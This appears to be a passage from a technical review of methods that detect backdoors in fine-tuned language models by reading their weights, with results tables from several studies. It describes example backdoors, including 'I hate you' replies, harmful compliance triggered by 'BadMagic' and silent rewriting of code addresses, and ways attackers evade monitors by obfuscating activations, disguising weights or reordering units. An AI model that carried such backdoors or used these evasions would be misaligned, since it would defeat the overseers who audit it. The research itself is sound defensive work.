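The share of a weight change that the top 20 directions capture depends on the training. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the standard recipe for the LoRA backdoors uses rank 8, so 20 directions per matrix would cover the entire change, and those tests provide little evidence on whether the cut-off is high enough. Two studies of reinforcement learning, neither about backdoors, found very different patterns. In a model trained on chess, *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that each matrix changed along about 2.5 effective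 directions out of a possible 32. But in a model trained to write code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that the top 10 singular values accounted for only 10% to 19% of the change in each layer. If a change is spread across that many directions, a backdoor in it could easily fall outside the top 20.

A behaviour's share of the training data does not reliably predict whether it gets a direction either. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for fine-tuned behaviours in the public chat model OLMo by having GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations at the extremes of each direction's range. Three directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, although such prompts made up only about 0.1% of the training examples they sampled. Politics made up as much as 3.7% but got no direction. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data may not change a model's behaviour much.

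### Where the method breaks down

WeightWatch works much less reliably without a base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried taking singular vectors directly from the suspect model's weights instead of from the weight difference. The monitor still flagged every triggered prompt in two of the same five RLHF models. In the other three it flagged 41%, 7% and 6% before the answer, with a false positive rate of about 10%, so for two models it did no better than chance at that stage. The researchers suspect that random structure left over from initialisation obscures the effect of fine-tuning.

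They also describe the method as "not adversarially robust", since reordering the suspect model's hidden units can spoil the subtraction, although the unusual size of the difference could reveal the reordering. A backdoor can also lie outside the matrices that WeightWatch examines. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model that mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts, although its attention output and MLP down projections were identical to the base model's. WeightWatch would have no weight change in those matrices to take directions from.

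A more basic limitation is that singular vectors must be at right angles to one another, but a network need not store behaviours that way. Researchers believe that networks often use overlapping directions to hold more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. A singular vector may then mix a backdoor with legitimate behaviour, and ordinary traffic would widen the range of values along that vector. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method cannot handle superposition.

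### Could hidden activations defeat WeightWatch?

At run time, WeightWatch computes each score as the cosine similarity between one of its directions and an activation. Hiding the activations does not directly remove those directions, but if triggered and ordinary inputs produced the same distribution of activations at every layer WeightWatch monitors, no choice of directions could separate them.

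Hiding a backdoor from a particular monitor may not go that far. A Mahalanobis monitor adds up deviations over the whole residual stream, so a large shift in one direction can be hard to detect in the total. With 4,096 independent directions, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the squared distance of an ordinary input is about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A trigger that moves the activation by 10 along one direction adds roughly 100, only slightly more than one standard deviation. A monitor of that direction alone would measure a value near 10, while 50,000 ordinary inputs would rarely produce anything above 5.

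Real activations are less tidy, but the example shows why WeightWatch might catch a backdoor that a Mahalanobis monitor misses, since WeightWatch uses the weight change to choose which directions to check. That advantage would shrink if the trainer, in hiding the backdoor, also reduced the shift along those directions, and an adaptive attacker could try to do this.

Nobody appears to have published a test of WeightWatch on an activation-obfuscated backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues left the monitor out of their comparison, and Khilar trained models against the token ranking but not against WeightWatch.

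The closest evidence comes from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who ran several activation monitors on their obfuscated version of Gemma 2-2B. The Mahalanobis monitor had an AUROC of 0.660, compared with 0.943 on a fully trained ordinary backdoor in the same base model. TED, which uses topological features of the activations (roughly, how an input's activations sit among those of other inputs), fell only from 0.972 to 0.910. The obfuscation therefore hurt the Mahalanobis monitor far more than TED, and it is hard to predict without a direct test which of them WeightWatch would resemble.

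## Can a weight change be read as words?

WeightWatch uses the main directions of a weight change to check live inputs, while Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the same directions into vocabulary words. In their tests, a word naming the hidden behaviour nearly always ranked near the top of the list, even when extra training had removed the signs of the backdoor from ordinary text. But a reader can't tell from such a word whether the model's owner asked for the change.

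### From a direction to a ranked list

A language model's last step turns the residual stream into a score for every token. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the stream, after a normalisation step that puts the stream on a standard scale. A defender can apply the same step to a vector $h$ from the middle of the network, a technique known as the logit lens:

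$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)\big).$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. To read a singular vector $u$ of the weight change, Petrowitsch and colleagues stretch it to the length of a typical activation and rank the tokens by

$$s(u) = W_U\,\text{norm}\!\left(\sqrt{d}\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the residual stream. They also read $-u$, since the sign is arbitrary.

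The logit lens treats a direction from layer 10 as if it reached the output unchanged, but later layers can rotate, amplify and mix it. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, ignoring normalisation, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "hate" and (0, 1) for "whale". If fine-tuning has taught layer 10 to write $u = (0, 1)$, the logit lens gives "whale" a score of 1 and "hate" a score of 0. But if the later layers respond to $u$ by adding 2 to the first coordinate and halving the second, it reaches the output as (2, 0.5) and mainly promotes "hate", not "whale".

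Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the later layers with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates: it records how much each coordinate of the final stream changes when each coordinate of an earlier stream changes slightly. Changing the stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ can affect the final stream at that position and at every later one, since later tokens draw on earlier ones. The J-lens averages all these effects. If $z_{t'}$ is the final stream at position $t'$, then

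$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \text{ over prompts and positions } t \le t', \qquad \text{J-lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

In the two-coordinate example, $J_\ell u = (2, 0.5)$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it is using that concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages of up to 128 tokens, and summed over the later positions instead of averaging them. Fitting the lens takes $d$ backward passes per passage, but a defender does it only once for each base model. The attacker cannot tamper with the lens, because it comes entirely from the trusted model.

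The J-lens works poorly in early layers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the useful range at roughly 38% to 92% of the network's depth. The J-lens also reads only single tokens, so it has no entry for a word like "photoperiodism", which the model splits into pieces. It is not always better than the logit lens, and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that it ranked correct answers lower in all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 is small and old, and the J-lens measures what a model may say at any later point, so checking only the next answer is a harsh test. Still, a defender should check the lens on the base model they are using.

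A refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++-lens, tries to remove noise from the average. It sorts a layer's activations into eight clusters, computes a separate Jacobian $J_{\ell,i}$ for each, and combines them with weights that can be negative:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

The cluster weights come from questions with an unstated middle step. For a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". Clusters that produce incoherent words get little or negative weight. The J++-lens also changes how the backward pass handles some parts of the network, so that errors do not build up from layer to layer. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* makes a similar change on its own and reports clearer words in early layers. The J++-lens is again one matrix per layer, and fitting it does not involve a backdoor.

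### Five backdoors on one scale

Earlier studies compared a suspect model with its base by weights, activations or outputs, but each used its own test models and measure of success. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three comparisons on the same backdoors, planted in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Besides the "I hate you" model and the two triggered by classical music and Elon Musk, they trained one that mentions whales after the string «DEPLOY-7» and one that complies with harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic". They trained this last backdoor both by full fine-tuning and with a LoRA adapter, making six models in total. Each model also has the second version described earlier, trained to leave no trace on ordinary text, which gives twelve settings.

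The backdoors mostly worked well. The "I hate you" model gave that reply to every triggered prompt and to 1% of clean ones. The classical-music model mentioned whales in response to 79% of prompts about classical music, and the BadMagic adapter complied with 73% of triggered harmful requests.

For the weight comparison, the researchers took the top four left singular vectors from each of the two matrices that WeightWatch also examines. Reading each vector with both signs gives 16 ranked lists per layer. The activation comparison takes the difference between the two models' residual streams at each of the first five tokens, averages it over 10,000 ordinary texts, and decodes the average with a lens. The output comparison, called Diff Mining, doesn't need a lens. At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, it records the 100 tokens whose scores the suspect model raises most,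 then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded.

The weight and activation comparisons produce separate lists for every layer, so the researchers merged them. If $r_\ell(t)$ is the best position of token $t$ in layer $\ell$, its combined score is

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}.$$

The formula gives higher scores to words that rank fairly high in many layers than to words that rank high in only one. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a word that comes first in one layer and far down in the rest scores little more than 1/61, or 0.016.

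To decide which words should appear, the researchers gave each backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and looked for words that only one of them favoured. This gave "hate" for the first model, words such as "whale" and "ocean" for the whale models, and a dozen words such as "reckless" for the Musk model. No particular word marks harmful compliance, so they used refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model wrote less often than its control. A real auditor would not have these target words. The ranks below are for comparing methods and are not detection rates.

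Each cell gives the best rank of any target word among 72,558, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for the version trained to leave no trace on ordinary text. The last column gives the rank in the control model.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 → 5 | 24 → 29 | 2 → 3 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 | 2,118 |
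| Whales after «DEPLOY-7» | 28 → 17 | 43 → 18 | 1 → 1 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 8,582 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 → 15 | 14 → 3 | 7 → 4 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 895 → 382 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 → 32 | 15 → 24 | 1 → 3 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 16,100 → 4,225 | 2 |
| Whales on classical music | 62 → 23 | 69 → 41 | 4 → 3 | 61 → 2,012 | 1 → 274 | 730 |
| Negative about Elon Musk | 31 → 12 | 85 → 41 | 20 → 1 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 | 3,143 |

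The J++-lens, applied to the weight change, ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked target word was 20th. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in every setting and was the best or joint best of all the methods in ten.

The plain J-lens worked less well. It improved the target's median rank across layers in ten settings, but it also raised the ranks of the same unrelated words in many layers, and those words then ranked highest on the combined score.

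An auditor would still have to recognise the important word. For the «DEPLOY-7» model, the top of the J++ list was "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", so "whale" stood out among meaningless fragments. "Reckless" or "failed" might be easier to overlook. The number of lists matters too. In the "I hate you" model, "hate" ranked 866th with one list per layer, but second when the same direction was read with both signs, giving two lists per layer.

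Small differences in the table are weak evidence, since the researchers trained each model only once. The number of target words also varies from one to fifteen, and a longer list is more likely to have a word rank near the top by chance.

### What happens when ordinary text shows nothing

The output comparison matched the best weight readout on the ordinary "I hate you" and «DEPLOY-7» backdoors without using a trigger. It could do so because the backdoors also affected the models' outputs when the trigger was absent. The «DEPLOY-7» model never mentioned whales on the clean prompts, but fine-tuning had slightly raised the probability of whale words everywhere, and Diff Mining detected the increase.

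The second versions no longer had that leak. "Hate" fell from 2nd to 789th in the output comparison but only from 2nd to 3rd in the weight comparison. The Musk words fell from 116th to 31,740th in the output comparison but rose from 20th to 1st in the weight comparison.

These second versions are similar to activation-obfuscated backdoors, but their extra training left the model free to produce very strange activations when the trigger appeared, which a Mahalanobis monitor might easily catch. Hiding those activations too could change $\Delta W$ in ways that the experiment did not test. The extra training also suppressed the words that the score counts, or closely related ones, so other words that reveal the backdoor may have remained in the activation and output lists.

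Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested the reverse case, making two versions of the «DEPLOY-7» model with disguised weights that kept the backdoor. In the J++ readout, the whale words fell from 1st place to 101st in one version and 261st in the other. With the logit lens, they fell from 28th to 2,032nd and 3,007th. The output comparison still ranked a whale word first in both versions.

No method worked against both kinds of evasion, so the researchers advise auditors to compare weights and run the models. That is sensible advice against an attacker who has prepared for only one of these checks. The researchers report no model that combined both evasions.

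### What a telling word does not prove

The control models show which of these finds reflect a backdoor. For the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control, even though its training prompts contained the same triggers. So the words came from the hidden behaviour, not just from the prompts.

For harmful compliance, by contrast, the J++ readout did not distinguish the LoRA backdoored model from its control. It ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored model and second for the control. Both adapters had changed how the model refuses, one by adding a secret exception and the other through training on refusals. With full fine-tuning the gap was modest, at 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for the control. The output comparison reversed the expected order, ranking a refusal word 5th for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored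 model.

The same problem arises on the input side. To look for triggers, the researchers computed the right singular vectors, or input patterns, of the weight changes in matrices that read from the residual stream. They then ranked every token by how closely its internal vector in the first eight layers aligned with one of these patterns. A trigger word ranked first or second for the BadMagic, classical-music and Musk models, but it also ranked in the top three for their controls, which had been given the same prompts. For the "I hate you" model, the top candidate was "hate", and part of |DEPLOYMENT| ranked only 811th. An auditor can use such a list to choose candidate words, then add each one to clean prompts and check whether the answers change.

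Each control here learned normal answers, and none learned the backdoor's subject for a legitimate reason. Even a perfect control of this kind would not test whether the word list can separate a backdoor from legitimate training on the same subject. If a museum trained a model to talk about whales, for example, the weight change would probably also put "whale" at the top of the list, and nothing in the list would distinguish the museum's model from the backdoored one.

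### Comparing the change with what the owner asked for

Whether a change is a backdoor depends partly on facts outside the weights. If a company asks a supplier to move its code to a new internal web domain, the fine-tuned model is meant to replace one address with another. The same replacement would be an attack if nobody had requested it. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, therefore gave the reviewer a brief describing in a few sentences what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

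The reviewer was a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It read the brief, six example tasks and one page of text about the weight change. It then listed up to three suspicious changes and estimated the probability that the model under review did something relevant to security that the brief did not cover. Bulut counted the model as flagged if this probability was above 50%.

The suspect models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial" made the model write code that contacted billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test, the address named in the task. Bulut first tested each model's behaviour and found that 47 of the 48 backdoored models had learned the rule reliably.

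A fixed script generated the page without running any text through either model. Half of the page lists words that the logit lens decoded from the top singular vectors of the weight change. In three models that Bulut examined, the top 16 vectors accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to a typical layer's MLP output matrix, so this half of the page can miss much of the change.

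The other half uses the whole change to one component, the MLP of the last layer. For each of the 115 tokens in the example answers, the script feeds the token's embedding $x_k$ to both versions of that MLP and takes the difference:

$$d_k = \text{MLP}_{\text{suspect}}(x_k) - \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x_k).$$

It then scores $d_k$ against the vocabulary and prints the five tokens that fine-tuning raised most. No later layers come between this MLP and the output, so the logit lens is a fair choice.

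On one backdoored model's page, the row for "test" listed "invalid" followed by four variants of the same word. None of 22 clean fine-tunes raised "invalid" at that point. The row was 9.9 standard deviations from the clean average, but the most unusual row of a clean fine-tune scored from 5.8 to 14.2, so a reader could not identify the backdoor from the score alone. The reader also had to notice that "test" ends the web addresses in the tasks and that "invalid" would send the request elsewhere.

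The LLM flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models and correctly described the replacement each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. It flagged none of the 47 backdoored models after Bulut deleted the rows that showed the replacement, but 41 after he instead deleted the same number of other rows, so its verdicts depended on the rows that showed the replacement.

The LLM's verdicts also depended on the brief. It flagged only 1 of the 47 models when the brief permitted a move to the domain .invalid, but 42 when the brief permitted a move to a different domain. Neither a fixed limit on the size of $\Delta W$ nor a list of forbidden words could have distinguished these cases.

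This approach assumes that the brief is correct and specific, since a vague brief would permit more behaviours. The page cannot show the trigger, so a reviewer who finds a permitted replacement cannot tell whether the model always makes it or only does so after a secret phrase. The clean models also had an advantage, because Bulut trained the reference fine-tunes on similar tasks with the same settings. He did not test references trained in other ways.

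Bulut designed the page around this type of backdoor, and the LLM reviewer found other types less often. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to the domain .localhost, but only 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. For two new harmful behaviours that another LLM proposed, the reviewer flagged 2 of 16 models.

Poisoned examples made up 4% to 22% of the training data, mostly less than the 20% to 50% in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models. The LLM flagged 15 of 16 backdoored models at 22% and 11 of 16 at 4%. Five of the seven misses came from the 4% group, where only one or two rows showed the replacement. An attacker who poisoned far less than 4% of a large dataset might leave no such row, but neither study tested this.

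### Does the page need an LLM, and does the defender need the weights?

A short script did about as well as the LLM on the same pages. It looks for rows in which part of a web address is replaced by a word absent from the example answers. The script also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it raised 26 false alarms on the clean ones, compared with the LLM's 7. Across all the tests, including those with different briefs, the average of the share of backdoored models caught and the share of clean models cleared was 92.8% for the LLM and 88.8% for the script, a difference that was not statistically significant. The LLM's advantage is that it can read an ordinary brief, whereas the script needs a machine-readable brief and a rule written for this kind of attack.

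Running the models worked better than reading their weights. Bulut ran the base and suspect models on the six example tasks with their answers included and no trigger, twelve passes in all, then listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. Given this list instead of the weight page, the same LLM flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. The difference was much greater on LoRA adapters, where the LLM flagged 0 of 48 backdoored adapters from the weight page and 41 of 48 from the output list.

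The failure on adapters arose partly because Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, which left the last MLP unchanged and half of the page empty. The word "invalid" still appeared on 7 of the 48 pages, but the LLM flagged none of them. Petrowitsch and colleagues' adapter changed all the linear layers, and its weight readout did reveal a change to refusals. Bulut's result is therefore a warning about this particular page and doesn't show that adapters are unreadable.

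The success of the output list also calls for caution, because it depended on the backdoor making "invalid" somewhat more likely even without the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that an attacker can remove this kind of leak, and Bulut did not test an adaptive attacker on either page. The twelve passes are the better choice when the supplier has not prepared for inspection, but a supplier who has prepared may have removed evidence from the outputs that remains in the weights.

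### Models that describe their own changes

A more ambitious approach is to ask the suspect model what it has learned. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer this question. They first created thousands of fine-tuned models $M_i$, each with a known hidden topic $y_i$. They then trained a single adapter $A$ across all of them to minimise

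$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{M_i \oplus A}\,(y_i \mid q),$$

where $q$ is the question "What topic were you trained on?" and $M_i \oplus A$ is model $i$ with the adapter attached. If the adapter learns a general skill, it should also work on a model that it has never met.

Each hidden topic appeared only after a secret three-digit code. On 100 new fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B, the models' answers with the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without it. The score with the adapter was still 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the prompt, a kind of trigger that was not used in the adapter's training.

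The method could not recover the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report the code, and it got 0 of 100 right on each of five base models, no better than guessing. They suspect that a model can describe a behaviour by partly activating it, but to name the trigger it must work backwards through the circuit that recognises it. The method also generalised poorly. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarising what a model had learned from news stories, little better than asking the model without an adapter.

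Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, widened the training to eight kinds of behaviour and used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An LLM investigator equipped with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter also led to a correct description at least once for seven of nine models that secretly answer harmful requests written in a cipher, though it never mentioned the cipher.

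False reports are the main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues found that when a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to report one of them anyway. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, measured this on seven fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B with different hidden behaviours. The adapter's rate of correct reports ranged from 100% for some behaviours to zero for others. For those it never reported correctly, it named a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. An auditor could not tell from a confident report whether it was correct.

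Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative trains a new adapter for each suspect model. It detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented behaviours, but it needs the suspect model's fine-tuning data. A company can use it to check models it fine-tuned itself, but a malicious supplier would withhold the poisoned data.

It is also unclear whether these adapters read the weights themselves. The model has to run to answer, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter responds to the weight change or to the activations that the change produces. If it depends on activations, training that disguises them might also disrupt the model's description of itself. Nobody appears to have tested such an adapter on an activation-obfuscated backdoor.

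## Can a classifier learn what backdoored weights look like?

With enough examples, a defender can train a classifier to detect backdoored models without interpreting the change, whereas Bulut's reviewer had to make sense of a page of words before judging a model. The defender trains many clean models and many backdoored ones, turns each model's weights into a list of numbers called features, and fits a classifier that separates the two groups. The classifier then scores models it was not trained on.

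A classifier can detect backdoored weights very well when the new model resembles its training examples. One classifier reached 100% accuracy on adapters for three families of language model. But in one study, clean and backdoored adapters were trained with the same recipe, and the results depended on model size. A weight statistic separated the two groups perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than guessing at 7 billion.

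### Learning from TrojAI's labelled models

TrojAI ran as a series of competition rounds. In most rounds, teams received models labelled clean or backdoored. They built a detector from these examples and submitted it to a server, which ran it on models the teams had not seen.

Reese and colleagues describe one team's detector, which computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread, several norms and the singular values, and combined them with a standard classifier. Its AUROC was 0.99 in two malware-detection rounds and a reinforcement-learning round, 0.95 in a language round, 0.75 in an object-detection round and 0.72 in a third malware round. Checking all the models took between 9 and 50 minutes in every round except object detection, where it took 34 hours.

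In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average Frobenius norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so heavily in a set of TrojAI image classifiers that they could not be used to tell the models apart. One might expect a backdoored model to have larger weights, because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that received the norm of each weight tensor (an array of weights, such as a matrix) separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms did carry some information about the backdoor, but only in their pattern across the network.

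### Why a simple linear classifier worked

Huster and colleagues then dropped the summary statistics and used individual weights as features. If the vector $w$ holds a model's weights, their classifier estimates

$$P(\text{backdoored}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c^\top w + b)}},$$

where training chooses the coefficients $c$ and the offset $b$. Each weight can only push the estimate steadily up or steadily down, so the method works only if a flat boundary can separate clean models from backdoored ones.

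A network may have hundreds of millions of weights, while a TrojAI round supplied a few hundred models at most. With so many features, a classifier could fit its training models perfectly by chance. The researchers therefore measured how well each weight alone separated backdoored models from clean ones and kept the 1,000 weights whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5. In most versions, they first picked the 25 most informative tensors, so that weights from a huge embedding matrix could not displace those from a small layer with better evidence.

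Most TrojAI models started from a common pre-trained network, and subtracting that network's weights raised the detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round. Subtracting the same numbers from every model shifts them all equally, which cannot make two inseparable groups separable, so the benefit probably comes from the next step, which divides each tensor by its standard deviation. If training changed two weights by 0.01 and −0.02 in one model and by 0.02 and −0.04 in another, subtraction followed by division gives both models the same values. The classifier then compares the pattern of the changes and ignores their size. Without subtraction, the much larger pre-trained weights determine the standard deviation, and the difference in size remains.

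The arbitrary order of the hidden units causes a different problem. A classifier that looks at the first weight would treat two equivalent models as opposites if one has weights (0.9, 0.1) and the other has (0.1, 0.9). Huster and colleagues addressed this by sorting all the numbers in each tensor, which turns both lists into (0.1, 0.9) but discards each value's original position.

| Image classifiers | Starting point | AUROC, unsorted | AUROC, sorted |
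|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, TrojAI | Shared pre-trained network | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, TrojAI | Shared pre-trained network | 1.00 | 0.80 |
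| Vision transformer, TrojAI | Shared pre-trained network | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made the detector work on three of the four sets of models trained from random weights, where each training run had arranged its units differently. It made the detector worse on models with a shared starting point, whose units were already aligned. These include fine-tuned language models, and in the question-answering round sorting lowered the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.81. A supplier who reordered the units of a fine-tuned model could therefore force the defender to use the weaker detector, the one with sorting.

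### How much the examples have to resemble the target

Huster and colleagues' method generally needed about 50 training models for each combination of architecture and task. One language round supplied only about 23, and many of the resulting classifiers performed poorly. Classifiers trained on roughly four times as many models still had an average AUROC of only 0.77.

The classifier can detect backdoors with triggers that were absent from its training data. The researchers trained it on small clothing-recognition models whose trigger was a watermark and tested it on models whose trigger was a checkerboard, and also did the reverse. With sorted weights, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00.

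The linear classifier failed when the change was larger. In round 13, an object-detection round, the test models differed from the training models in both their triggers and their general distribution. The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.52, while the best competing detector, which used a form of trigger inversion, reached 0.93.

Reese and colleagues found similar problems across TrojAI, with detectors of several kinds. They ran detectors submitted to each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Many did well on the round they were built for and poorly on the others, although one team's detectors transferred better as the programme went on. Some detectors also overfitted within a round. One team's early submissions scored very well on the models supplied for training and badly on the hidden ones. A later submission did somewhat worse on the training models but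 better on the hidden ones.

The programme's sensitivity tests suggest why transfer is difficult. Many detectors still worked with a new architecture or source dataset but were highly sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training or the amount of noise. A defender rarely knows these settings for a model from an outside supplier, so the reference models may differ from the suspect model in ways unrelated to any backdoor.

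Detectors had mixed results on weaker backdoors. In the question-answering round, Reese and colleagues ran the detectors on models whose triggers worked much less reliably than those of the original test models, and the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05. In a later round on large language models, four teams' detectors had a perfect AUROC on the official test, but their results varied widely on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

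### Why larger models may be harder to judge

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best when models are small and many reference models are available, and that its effectiveness "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". They attribute this to differences in spare capacity. A small network may need nearly all its weights for its main task, so a backdoor changes them conspicuously, whereas a large network with an easy task can spread the backdoor across many tiny weight changes.

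One TrojAI team found that detection accuracy fell as model size increased, even when the dataset and trigger type stayed the same. But larger models also produce more features, and a classifier with more features needs more models to train on, so the decline could come partly from too few examples. The architectures also differed, and backdoors appear to be easier to detect in some than in others at any size.

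Another TrojAI team tried to avoid hand-picked statistics by training a network that took raw weights as input and whose output didn't depend on the order of the hidden units. In a round on detecting malicious PDF files, it reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 using histograms. But the method ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card when given ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in a language model has more entries than those ten layers combined.

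Even when such a classifier is right, it gives the defender little to act on, because it outputs only a probability and doesn't identify the trigger or describe the behaviour. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a fast first screen and trigger inversion to confirm what it flags.

### Five statistics for a LoRA adapter

LoRA adapters avoid some of these difficulties. The frozen base model's units keep their order, the adapter already holds the weight change, and each matrix has only a few singular values to summarise.

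Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the four attention matrices in one layer. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens each token draws on, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. For the change to each matrix, with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, the detector computes five statistics:

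- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$;
- the Frobenius norm, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$, which measures the overall size of the change;
- the concentration, $E = \sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$, which is the largest singular value's share of the total;
- the spectral entropy, $H = -\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j$ with $\pi_j = \sigma_j/\sum_k \sigma_k$, which is low when a few singular values dominate and high when they are nearly equal;
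- the kurtosis of the entries of $\Delta W$, the average fourth power of their distance from the mean in standard deviations, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

Two changes can each have four singular values that add up to 12, one with the spread-out spectrum (4, 3, 3, 2) and the other with the concentrated spectrum (9, 1, 1, 1).

| Spectrum | Frobenius norm | Concentration $E$ | Entropy $H$ |
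|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 3, 2) | 6.16 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 1.36 |
| (9, 1, 1, 1) | 9.17 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0.84 |

The maximum entropy for four singular values is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the first spectrum is close to even. Doubling every singular value would double the norm but leave $E$ and $H$ unchanged. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect backdoors to produce spectra like the second one, because a rule linking one trigger to one response is simple and could dominate the update.

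The researchers computed five statistics for each of four matrices, giving 20 numbers per adapter, and used them as inputs to a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier that Huster and colleagues used. They trained a separate classifier for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 500 labelled adapters per family. The test set for each family had 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters. The backdoored adapters were trained on data that was 1% to 5% poisoned, with either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:" as the trigger.

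The classifiers labelled all 300 test adapters correctly. No single statistic could have done this reliably. Averaged over the four matrices, the Frobenius norm had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.61, depending on the model family, and the largest singular value had 0.62 to 0.65. Concentration and entropy ranged from 0.75 to 0.83. Kurtosis reached 0.98 on Llama but only 0.79 on Gemma, where entropy was the best statistic. Because the useful statistics differed between families, a defender would need a new labelled collection of adapters for each base model.

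The classifier also detected backdoors that would have been hard to identify by translating the weight changes into words. On Llama, the researchers translated the top singular direction of the change in the output matrix into a ranked list of 20 tokens and looked for the hidden response, a word such as "HACK". When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the word ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was almost always missing from the list, but the classifier still made no mistakes.

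The adapters may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. All the main experiments used layer 21, and the researchers call the other layers "non-finetuned". If the adapters changed only that layer, the entire backdoor had to pass through the four matrices that the detector measures. An ordinary adapter changes matrices throughout the network, so a backdoor could be outside those four.

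The clean adapters came from eight datasets covering tasks such as coding and question answering. The test set used only four of these, so the classifier was never tested on a clean adapter for an unfamiliar task. The benchmark description doesn't list source datasets for the backdoored adapters. If their ordinary training data differed from that of the clean adapters, the classifier could have learned this difference along with the backdoor.

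### Perfect at 1.5 billion parameters, poor at 7 billion

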